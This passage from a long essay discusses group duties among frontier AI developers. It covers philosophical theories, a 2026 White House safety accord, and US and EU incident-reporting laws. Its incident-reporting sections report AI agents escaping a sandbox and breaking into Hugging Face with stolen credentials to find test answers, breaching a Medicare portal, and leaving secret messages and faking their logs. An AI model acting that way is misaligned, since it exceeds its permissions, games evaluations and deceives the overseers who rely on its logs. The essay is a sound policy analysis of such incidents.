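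Aas's question about reasons is harder. A developer's commercial reason for not paying for evaluation by itself is a much weaker reason for being unwilling to pay if its rivals do too. But Aas warns against treating conditional intentions as trivial. Whether a company should intend to join depends on whether it would be right to join once the others had. A company that believed a common record would help criminals exploit the faults it described would have to defend that belief or propose a safer format. The four could also worry that a fifth developer would stay out of the fund and undercut them.

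Legal obstacles could prevent willing companies from acting. For example, if competition law kept rivals from agreeing on how to share a cost, the fund might fail Aas's last condition. Aas's discussion of the German officers suggests that the companies should first see whether they can remove the obstacle, perhaps by asking a regulator for permission or letting an outside body run the fund.

These conditions make a good case for a joint duty to keep an incident record and a less certain one for a joint duty to fund evaluation. A developer that has done nothing about the record may still have an excuse if it reasonably doubts that the others will act and is ready to join them if they do. Outsiders can't inspect its intentions, but a company that is ready can easily show it, for example with a public offer to join on stated terms, a draft format for the reports or a team assigned to the work.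 Without any such evidence, there is little reason to believe that the company is only waiting for its rivals.

These four companies may also not be the right group. Aas suggests that membership depends on whose willingness to help might make a difference. A small company with a popular coding agent could then belong to the group that must keep the incident record, even if it trains no frontier models and has no part in funding their evaluation. The companies may disagree about who belongs, and they have no common body that could decide for them.

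## The view that only organised bodies can hold duties

Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith think that without an organised body, the four frontier developers have no duty as a group. On their view, a duty has to belong to something that can decide whether to fulfil it, and the developers as a group cannot make that decision.

This view gives each company a duty of its own to deal with the lack of organisation, so it does not excuse a company that would rather do nothing. What the duty requires depends on what kind of group the companies form.

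### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

In *Group Duties* (2019), Collins divides groups into three kinds. A collective is a group agent, such as a company or a state, whose members go along with its decisions. The members of a coalition share a goal and are ready to respond to one another in pursuing it, but they have no procedure for deciding anything together. Neighbours who want slower traffic and encourage one another's efforts to get it are a coalition until they set up an association with a committee. Any other set of agents, such as everyone who owns a red car, is a combination.

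Collins thinks that, among groups, only collectives can have duties of their own. A duty requires its bearer to take moral reasons into account when deciding what to do. Each of the neighbours can do that, and so can a committee that acts for them, but until the committee exists, the neighbours as a group cannot.

Defenders of joint duties reply that the neighbours could hold the duty together. Collins's 2013 paper *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* gives a reason to doubt this. If agents can have duties only to do what they can do, it is doubtful that any individual can have a duty to do something that requires a group. One neighbour can write to the council or park a car where it slows the traffic, but cannot do what the whole street could.

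| Kind of group | What connects the members | Who has duties | What a member must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Only the description that picks them out | Each member | Whatever is best, given what it expects the others to do |
| Coalition | A shared goal and a readiness to respond to one another | Each member | Its part in a good pattern of action, presuming that the others will do theirs |
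| Collective | A procedure for making decisions | The group and its members | Use its role to help the group fulfil the group's duty |

The instructions for combinations and for coalitions can lead to different results. Suppose two developers must each choose a format for incident reports without consulting the other. If both choose a detailed format, their combined record is worth 10 to the public, on some scale. If both choose a brief one, it is worth 4. If they choose differently, nobody can compare the reports and the record is worth nothing.

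A developer in a combination has to estimate the probability, p, that the other will choose the detailed format. The expected value of choosing the detailed format is 10p and that of choosing the brief one is 4(1 − p), so the detailed format is better only if p is greater than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If both developers estimate p to be lower than that, both will choose the brief format. Each will have made the best choice given its expectations, but the public will have a worse record than it could have had.

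A developer in a coalition asks instead which pair of choices would be best. The best pair is for both companies to use the detailed format, so the developer uses it. Game theorists call this kind of problem Hi-Lo, and the economist Michael Bacharach used it to argue that people sometimes reason as members of a team. The other company may not be reasoning this way, and then the detailed report is wasted, so it is sensible to expect this reasoning only from companies that have some evidence of a shared goal.

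### Three strangers and a boat

A man is drowning off a beach. Three strangers are on the sand, and there is a rowing boat that takes three people to launch. The strangers stay on their towels, and the man drowns.

None of the strangers could have saved him alone, so none had a duty to save him. According to Collins, they had no duty as a group either, because they had no way to make group decisions. So it seems that nobody failed in a duty to save him, which many people find hard to believe.

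Virginia Held had used similar cases in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) to argue that unorganised groups can be responsible for what they fail to do. In one, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another, although they could obviously stop him together. In the other, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and can't agree on how to free him. Held does not blame the passers-by for failing to use a particular method, since it wasn't obvious which was right, but she thinks they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose one.

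Collins can agree with much of this while placing the responsibility on individuals. Each stranger on the beach had a duty to take steps towards forming a collective, which would then have had a duty to rescue the man. Each should have stood up, shouted to the others and run to the boat, adjusting to how the others reacted. The collective can be simple. If one stranger says "lift when I count to three" and the other two go along, they have a procedure that lasts long enough to launch the boat.

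Roughly, a person has such a duty if the outcome is morally urgent, nobody else is going to bring it about, the people involved would probably succeed if they all took such steps, and the steps aren't too demanding. Someone who sees that the other two are asleep and can't be woken may have to do something else, such as phoning the coastguard.

A critic of this view can ask why the strangers had to organise a rescue if nobody had a duty to carry one out. Wringe would say that the group's obligation to save the man explains what each of them had to do. But the man's danger can explain it just as well. Someone who can't swim has no duty to swim out to the man, but must still call a lifeguard because the man is drowning.

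How serious it is to omit a small act depends on what was at stake. A person who lets someone die by not calling an ambulance has only failed to make a phone call. In the same way, the strangers' failure to get organised can be a serious wrong. That accusation may still seem too mild, since the man's family would want to say that the strangers let him die.

The two views give different verdicts if all three strangers shout but none can hear the others over the wind. Wringe could say that the group failed in its obligation even though its members did all they could. On Collins's view, nobody breached a duty and the death was a misfortune. The family would seem to gain little from Wringe's verdict, since nobody could apologise or pay compensation on the group's behalf.

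A developer that has neither proposed a common record nor answered a rival's proposal for one hasn't done the equivalent of running to the boat, so it can't excuse itself by saying that the industry isn't organised.

### Better members or better groups

Lawford-Smith's *What 'We'?* (2015) criticises writers who say that "we" ought to solve some problem when the people they mean have no way of acting together. A reader may agree with such a claim and still not know what to do.

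Lawford-Smith suggests two remedies. One is for individuals to become better at responding to one another, so that they can produce good results without a formal organisation. The other is to build groups that can act and give those groups the obligation.

The people on the beach need only respond to one another, because they can all see the boat and the job takes minutes. A shared incident record runs for years, and somebody has to keep deciding which reports to accept, how to protect confidential details and whether to admit new members. Companies that respond to one another could start such a record, but it would be difficult to run one without an organisation.

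On Collins's account, the members of a collective must use their roles to help it do its duty, so once an organisation exists, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that safety is now the organisation's job. A company that joined an incident body and then withheld reports from it would breach its duty as a member, even if the body was also failing in its own duty.

### What six companies signed at the White House

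Several developers have taken a step towards organising. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that US President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page document on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models.

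The document was published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

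1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
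4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls, receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer is a version of the duty to support independent evaluation. None of the four requires a company to publish incident data, although the government's AI task force told the companies in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

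Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It created no new regulatory requirements, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

At first the accord had no deadlines either. The task force and the companies set them at a meeting on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. They are the same for all six companies. SpaceX took part in place of xAI.

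| Deadline | What each company has undertaken |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to check how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee, which would check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

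These dates make some breaches easy to detect. If Meta has no external auditor on 1 January, it has missed the deadline, even if it intends to hire one later. But a company that hires an auditor on 30 December for a brief, superficial review has met the deadline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards, and that companies face no penalty for being late.

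The last undertaking is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January. A company that tried to arrange a meeting but couldn't find a date would still have kept this undertaking.

### Joint in name, mostly separate in content

Despite the name "Joint Commitment", all four layers describe things that each company does for itself. Google needs its own controls, team, auditor and board committee. If OpenAI hires no auditor, Google can still comply fully with the third layer, and nothing in the four layers requires Google to pay for an auditor at OpenAI. The trio that promised to paint David's house all had to answer for the unpainted wall, but each company here has made a promise only about its own conduct.

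Mascellino reports that the companies also undertook to hold regular meetings to work out shared safety standards, which no company can do alone. If the meetings stop because nobody calls them, all six companies share the failure in a way they would not if OpenAI lacked an auditor. None of the deadlines agreed in December is for common standards. The minimum standards due in January are "internal", so each company could meet that deadline with a different set.

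The accord therefore does little to create a joint duty to pay for evaluation, but it makes each company's own duty more definite by adding a date and a rough description of what the company must do. A company that evaluated its models carefully but had no outside auditor would now be breaking its word. Before the accord, it could have said that it was meeting an imperfect duty in its own way.

Before September, the frontier developers looked more like a combination than a coalition. They worked on similar problems, and some of their leaders wanted similar safeguards, but they had given one another little reason to rely on a common plan. Six leading companies have now publicly endorsed the same safeguards and agreed to keep meeting. The signatories are plausibly a coalition for the limited goal of having outsiders check each company's controls, though Huang exaggerated when he told reporters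 that developers were "moving together as one". If they are a coalition, each should do its part on the presumption that the others will do theirs, and should not delay hiring an auditor to see whether its rivals hire one first.

The six companies are still closer to a combination when it comes to a common fund. The accord does not call for pooling money, and a company that supports audits of its own models may have no interest in paying for audits of a rival's. The six are not a collective either. They can discuss a standard at their meetings, but they have no rule for deciding whether the group has adopted it if Meta rejects what the other five want.

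The developers may have the beginnings of an organised body in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Forum. If the Forum has its own procedure for making decisions, it can have duties, but only to do what it is able to do. It might have a duty to design a common reporting format, but the duty to publish incidents that its members refuse to tell it about would stay with the members.

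### What the signatories owe one another

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert used the term "joint commitment" long before the White House adopted it. In *Walking Together* (1990), she describes two people, Jack and Sue, out on a walk. If they are walking together and Jack draws ahead without a word, Sue can call him back and rebuke him. She would have no complaint about him speeding up if they merely happened to be walking side by side.

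Gilbert explains the difference by saying that Jack and Sue have committed themselves jointly. People do this when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and all of them know that everyone has done so. Jack and Sue then share one commitment that neither can cancel alone, so Jack needs Sue's agreement if he wants to turn back. Each also owes it to the other to act on the commitment, and has the standing to demand that the other do so.

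A personal decision works differently. If Jack decides by himself to walk ten miles, he can change his mind after six, and nobody has grounds to complain.

Gilbert also treats ordinary agreements as joint commitments, so the parties to a joint commitment don't all have to do the same thing. If two flatmates agree that one will cook and the other will clean, each owes the other the performance of both tasks. The accord may work in the same way. Google could owe it to OpenAI, Anthropic and the others to hire an auditor, even though that auditor examines only Google's models.

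If so, the public signing made a difference. Before it, Google could have adopted a policy of outside audits and dropped it a month later. Now Google would need the other signatories' agreement to drop it, and any of them could demand that Google keep its word. The same probably goes for the president if he signed as a party rather than a witness, though a president who wants companies to police themselves may not use that standing much.

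A company might object that its executives signed only to satisfy the White House. That would matter less to Gilbert than to many philosophers, because she thinks a joint commitment can bind people even if they made it under pressure. But she does not regard this obligation as a moral one. In her view, Sue can demand that Jack keep walking because of what they have done together, whatever the moral merits of the walk. Trump's phrase "morally binding" therefore needs a further argument, such as that the companies ought not to mislead people who take them at their word.

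Rivals are not ideal enforcers. They have some reason to complain when a company skips its audit, since that company saves money and can release a model sooner. But they may also prefer not to draw attention to a rule they find inconvenient themselves. And because the parties to a joint commitment can release one another, they could all quietly agree to let a deadline pass, and none of them would then have grounds for complaint.

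Lena, who runs the small accounting firm, is not a party to the accord. She did not express readiness to be committed to anything, and neither did the customer who lost the backups. On Gilbert's theory, the accord gives her no standing to demand that Google hire an auditor, just as a stranger on the pavement has no standing to demand that Jack slow down for Sue.

Lena may have another kind of claim. Under the interest theory, a promise to one person can give another person a right, but the accord promises an audit without naming anyone who is to benefit from it. One can prove that Google hired no auditor without mentioning Lena, so she fails Bentham's test. She also has none of the powers that the will theory requires.

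Lena does gain a clearer basis for criticism. She no longer has to persuade Google that outside audits are part of its duty, because Google has said it will have them. She could also ask the other signatories why they haven't held Google to the accord. Under Gilbert's theory, none of them would owe her an answer, but staying silent would embarrass them.

### Plans for a standards body

Outsiders would have an easier time if they could complain to a single organisation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such an organisation before they signed the accord. It would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had started the discussion in July with an essay proposing a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

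FINRA is a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join it and pay its fees, and it can fine or expel them if they break its rules. It has a board and procedures for reaching decisions, so it is a collective in Collins's terms. A similar body for AI could have a duty to test every new frontier model, and its members would have duties to give it access and follow its rules.

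In September, Musk suggested a looser arrangement in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let rivals test their models for safety before release. This resembles Lawford-Smith's first remedy, because the companies would respond to one another without creating an organisation to decide for them. It could start sooner than a standards body and might reach companies that would never join an American one. But each company would be judging a competitor's product, and if Google's testers found a dangerous fault in an OpenAI model and OpenAI disagreed, nobody would have the job of settling the dispute.

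Hassabis's plan is closer to the second remedy. To succeed, the new body would need powers that three companies can't give it by themselves. They could agree to obey it, but they couldn't make Meta or xAI join, and a member that disliked its findings could leave. Brokers can't leave their industry's body so easily, because US law requires them to belong.

Testing alone would not be enough. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She says the missing pieces include a rule that companies must fix the faults testers find and a "clear allocation of responsibilities". A body that tests a model and sends its developer a worrying report has done its duty, but someone must still have the duty to delay the release.

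On Collins's account, the three companies have duties to take reasonable steps towards a body that could do the work, even without a perfect plan. These steps include drafting the body's rules, inviting Meta and xAI to join, and asking Congress to give it the powers it lacks. A company that joined the talks only to prolong them would breach its duty even though the body didn't exist yet.

### The antitrust problem

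Companies that organise for safety are also competitors making agreements with one another. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It generally allows competitors to reach the same decision independently, even if each watches what the others do.

This legal distinction is awkwardly close to the philosophical one. Companies in a combination each decide what is best given what they expect from the rest, while companies in a coalition follow a common pattern because they trust one another to follow it too. Stronger evidence that frontier developers share a goal and rely on one another makes it easier to argue that they have an agreement. An agreement isn't automatically illegal, since a court would also have to consider its effect on competition. But a careful lawyer might advise a company to avoid the conversations that Collins thinks it has a duty to start.

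The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree on. Rubio-Licht reports that Amodei has argued for pacing frontier development. If rivals agreed to slow down, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more in the meantime, so the agreement would be an obvious target for an antitrust suit.

An agreement to describe deleted backups in the same format would have no such direct effect. The companies could reduce the risk further by having an outside organisation receive the reports and remove commercial secrets before rivals see them.

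A common fund for evaluation probably lies between the two. Sharing the cost of tests need not limit competition, but when the companies met to arrange it, they might be tempted to agree on other things, such as how long testing should take and therefore how soon anyone can release a model. A standards body with the power to block releases would need even more legal care, and the case for asking the government first is much stronger there.

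Legal risk can excuse a company from some steps, because the duty to organise can impose only a limited burden. It doesn't excuse a company from asking a regulator which steps are legally safe, since the company can do that without speaking to its rivals. A government can also remove much of the need for an agreement by requiring each company to report its incidents. The government then has to specify what each company must report.

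## How laws decide who must report AI incidents

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed laws that require some AI developers to report some incidents. Unlike the White House accord, a law can impose a duty on a company that never agreed to it. But the legal duty may be smaller than the one people thought developers had.

Suppose frontier developers already had a vague moral duty to share what they learn from their failures. A law could make the whole duty definite by settling who must do what, and by when. Or it could create a narrower duty and leave the rest vague. If someone asks a company that has obeyed the law to do more, the company can answer that it has nothing left to do only if the law defined the whole duty.

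### Who has to report

*SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires every "frontier developer" to report certain incidents to the state. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and only they face a penalty for not reporting.

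The law gives the duty to report AI incidents to whoever fits a description, without naming companies such as Google or OpenAI. Scots law gives executors their duties in the same way, but an executor has to be appointed. A company comes under the AI law without any appointment, by starting a large enough training run.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold and take effect on 1 January 2027. Both define a "person" to include a joint venture or a group of persons acting in concert, so two companies that trained a model together could have the duty as a group. Attending the same meetings doesn't make the signatories of the White House accord such a group, since each trains its own models.

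Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it indicates danger only roughly. A company that matched the best models using less computing power might have no duty to report anything. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a fixed threshold. A law written that way would track the most capable models more closely, but companies could dispute whether it applied to them. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, including its threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) includes the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it puts the law into practice.

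The state laws also partly resolve Lena's problem, in which the company that trained a model and the company that built a product on it could each tell her to ask the other. The company that trained the model must report, because its duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models. The product company has no such duty unless it has also trained a frontier model. But it may hold the only records of what the agent did, and the reporting rules don't require it to pass them on. The model's developer faces no reporting deadline until it learns of the incident.

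In the EU, the duty to report falls on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A separate rule, Article 73, covers serious incidents involving AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The maker of a product might therefore have to report as well, but only if the product is classed as high-risk, which an ordinary coding agent usually isn't.

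Developers can also sign the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which helps them show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to only a few providers.

### What they have to report

The three American laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. One of four things must happen:

1. Somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
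2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

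Deleted backups fall far short of this threshold. California's law counts intangible property, so lost files can qualify, but a customer would have to lose more than $1 billion worth of them. A developer also would not have to report the theft of its model's weights as a critical safety incident unless the theft led to one of the listed kinds of harm, even if the model was the most capable in the world.

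*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a much broader working definition of an incident, which includes near misses. In the state laws, only the fourth category can cover a near miss, and only if the model deceived its developer.

The EU's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, has no minimum number of victims or dollars. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

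- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A customer who lost ten years of accounts might be able to call that serious harm to property. But the definition requires a harmful result, so an agent's failed attempt to delete the accounts would not meet it.

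| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| **What counts** | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Serious incidents with one of the listed results |
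| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts that support a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay", with fixed deadlines in the code |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
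| **Must the developer publish it?** | No | No, though the office may consider requiring more | No | No |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU code sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

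The American reports can be very short. They give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. EU reports must also cover possible corrective measures under Article 55(1)(c), which is quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials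 and other methods to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said five days later that they were its own.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the breach against the four categories that the state laws share. Three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur, since nobody died or was injured and the financial damage was limited. Only the fourth category, deception, could apply, and it has three conditions.

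The first is that the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, since the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. More evidence came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation. Mission Local reports that they found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like an attempt to subvert monitoring than finding an unexpected way to solve a task does.

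The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is probably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether the agents would deceive the company. KQED described the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception.

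The last condition is the hardest to meet. The incident must demonstrate a materially higher risk of a catastrophe that injures more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. Agents that can escape a sandbox and attack a company by themselves arguably demonstrate this. But almost any gain in hacking ability makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that a breach with so little damage was close enough to one.

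California officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The findings METR and Redwood published after his statement may make the first condition easier to satisfy, but they don't resolve the difficulty with the last one.

Arnold and Llerena consider the reporting rule circular. The law requires a report only if a model deceived someone and the risk has risen, but officials may need a detailed account of the incident to know whether those conditions are met. It would make more sense to require a brief notice whenever something alarming happens and then let officials ask for more detail.

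California would have learned little even from a mandatory report, which would not have had to explain how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape or whether earlier incidents should have warned it. The public learned more from OpenAI's own disclosures and from the outside investigators whom OpenAI let in, but these investigators agreed to limits. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and did not look into how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

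The European rules did somewhat better. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. But the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. TNW points out that the duties in Article 55 begin once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. A similar doubt arose after OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI filed a report with the EU, but nobody said under which obligation, and there was no sign of theft or measurable harm.

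### A breach in Australia and nineteen published cases

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

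None of the four reporting rules would clearly have brought the news to Australia sooner. An incident with minor effects probably falls below the American thresholds. The rules require developers to report only to officials in California, New York, Illinois or the EU, not to the organisation their agent broke into. Short deadlines would not have helped much either if OpenAI was slow to discover the breach, because the state deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred.

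This omission is odd, because the owner of a breached system is the easiest claimant to identify. The owner has a claim against the developer, just as Ann has a claim against Carl for flattening her roses. The owner also needs a warning more urgently than a regulator does, to find out what the agent took and fix the vulnerability. A developer could send that warning privately.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers can now test their own agents for the same behavior, which they could not do if OpenAI had only reported the cases confidentially to California.

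But OpenAI decided what to publish and when. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 19 cases are nearly all the serious ones or a small selection. OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour in training, evaluation or deployment, PYMNTS reported. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a rival that lists fewer cases has safer agents, worse monitoring or a higher threshold for reporting.

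When disclosure is voluntary, companies may also have a reason to keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A common rule would weaken this incentive by requiring every company to disclose the same kinds of incident.

### Telling a regulator and telling the public

The laws require developers to file confidential reports with a regulator. Informing the public is a separate duty, which the laws do not impose. A confidential report to California does not warn Lena, and a developer that publishes a blog post must still file with the state.

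The state laws do not require incident reports to be published, and they exempt the reports from the rules that let members of the public request government records. California's law allows officials to pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but it does not list other developers as recipients.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and publishing the details before it was fixed would have helped human attackers exploit it. California's legislature similarly found that disclosing incident information could threaten public safety or compromise the response. Reports can also contain trade secrets.

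Confidentiality may also make reports more candid. An engineer can tell a regulator that the company ignored two earlier warnings, but the same admission in a public report would help the company's competitors and anyone suing it. The European Commission has tried to encourage candour by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal notes that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

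A duty to report confidentially can also cover more incidents, because companies would press legislators to keep the list of reportable events short if every report became public. Arnold and Llerena therefore want broader reporting with clear confidentiality rules, and would let companies anonymise and combine some reports.

These reasons are strongest in the first days after an incident. Once the flaw has a fix, the details help attackers much less but still help other developers. Arnold and Llerena also observe that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from public discussion, which included employees of OpenAI and its competitors. A state agency with a few specialists could not easily have replaced that discussion.

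Illinois already accepts redacted publication of audit reports. From 2028, large developers there must have an independent audit each year and publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, leaving out sensitive passages. An incident report is harder to redact because it may describe one particular weakness. But a short public account of what the agent did and what the developer changed, published some months later, would usually reveal little sensitive information.

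Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information. New York's office must do the same from 2028, and the Illinois agency from 2029. This partly answers who should keep a common record, since each state has given the job to one of its own agencies. But such summaries work best with hundreds of reports from dozens of companies. With only a handful of frontier developers and such a high threshold for reporting, an agency may have one or two incidents to describe. It would then struggle to give useful details without revealing which company was involved.

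New York has the most room to change this. Its law authorises the office that receives reports to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including requirements covering what happened after an incident. Developers have no duty to publish now, but officials might be able to create one without a new statute. In Hohfeld's terms, the office's ability to create the duty is a power, and the developers' exposure to it is a liability.

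The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement that lets developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another. This would give other developers the warning that the state laws do not provide. However, it was unclear how the companies were using the agreement. It also covers only risks to national security and public safety, so a fault that deletes an accountant's backups would probably not qualify.

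### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends seven changes to the American and European rules. Most would add work for developers that already have to report. A few would require others to act or would send the information to new recipients.

| Recommendation | Does it add duty-bearers? | Does it add to what they must do? | Does it create a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
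| Include near misses | No | Yes | No |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Possibly in the EU, where it could reach developers with no model on the market | Yes | No |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Yes, the investigators | Yes, since developers would have to cooperate | Yes, the investigators |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | No, but it helps identify the right developer | Yes | No |
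| Specify what data developers must preserve | No | Yes | No |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | No | No, though it makes reporting less risky | No |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share lessons | Yes, whoever follows up and passes on the lessons | Yes | Yes, other developers |

Near misses would be the largest addition, and the hardest to define. A coding agent might try to delete the wrong folder thousands of times a day and have its permissions stop it each time. A regulator would learn little from thousands of identical reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Under that approach, a developer could periodically report the number of routine failures, but would have to describe the first case of an agent getting around its permissions.

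The proposal on attribution would help identify which company has to report an incident, without extending the duty to anyone new. When Hugging Face detected the attack, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose. If OpenAI had never made the connection, nobody would have known which company had to report, even if the law had placed the duty on the right kind of company.

Records matter for a similar reason. If a developer deletes its logs after two weeks and discovers an incident after two months, it can report the incident on time but explain almost nothing about it. Requiring companies to keep logs would not be enough, because some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. Companies would also need records that their agents could not alter.

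Independent investigators would make the biggest difference. A developer can now invite outsiders, choose which weeks they examine and ask them not to examine its own decisions. If a law required an investigation after serious incidents, someone other than the developer could set these terms. The legislature would still have to specify who appoints the investigators and what they may see, or it would create another task that no one in particular is responsible for.

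The last proposal comes closest to the duty this discussion began with, because it would ensure that lessons reached other developers. It would work best if one body collected those lessons. If four regulators did, each could circulate a slightly different account of the same incident, and developers would again have to compare incompatible reports.

### What the laws leave unassigned

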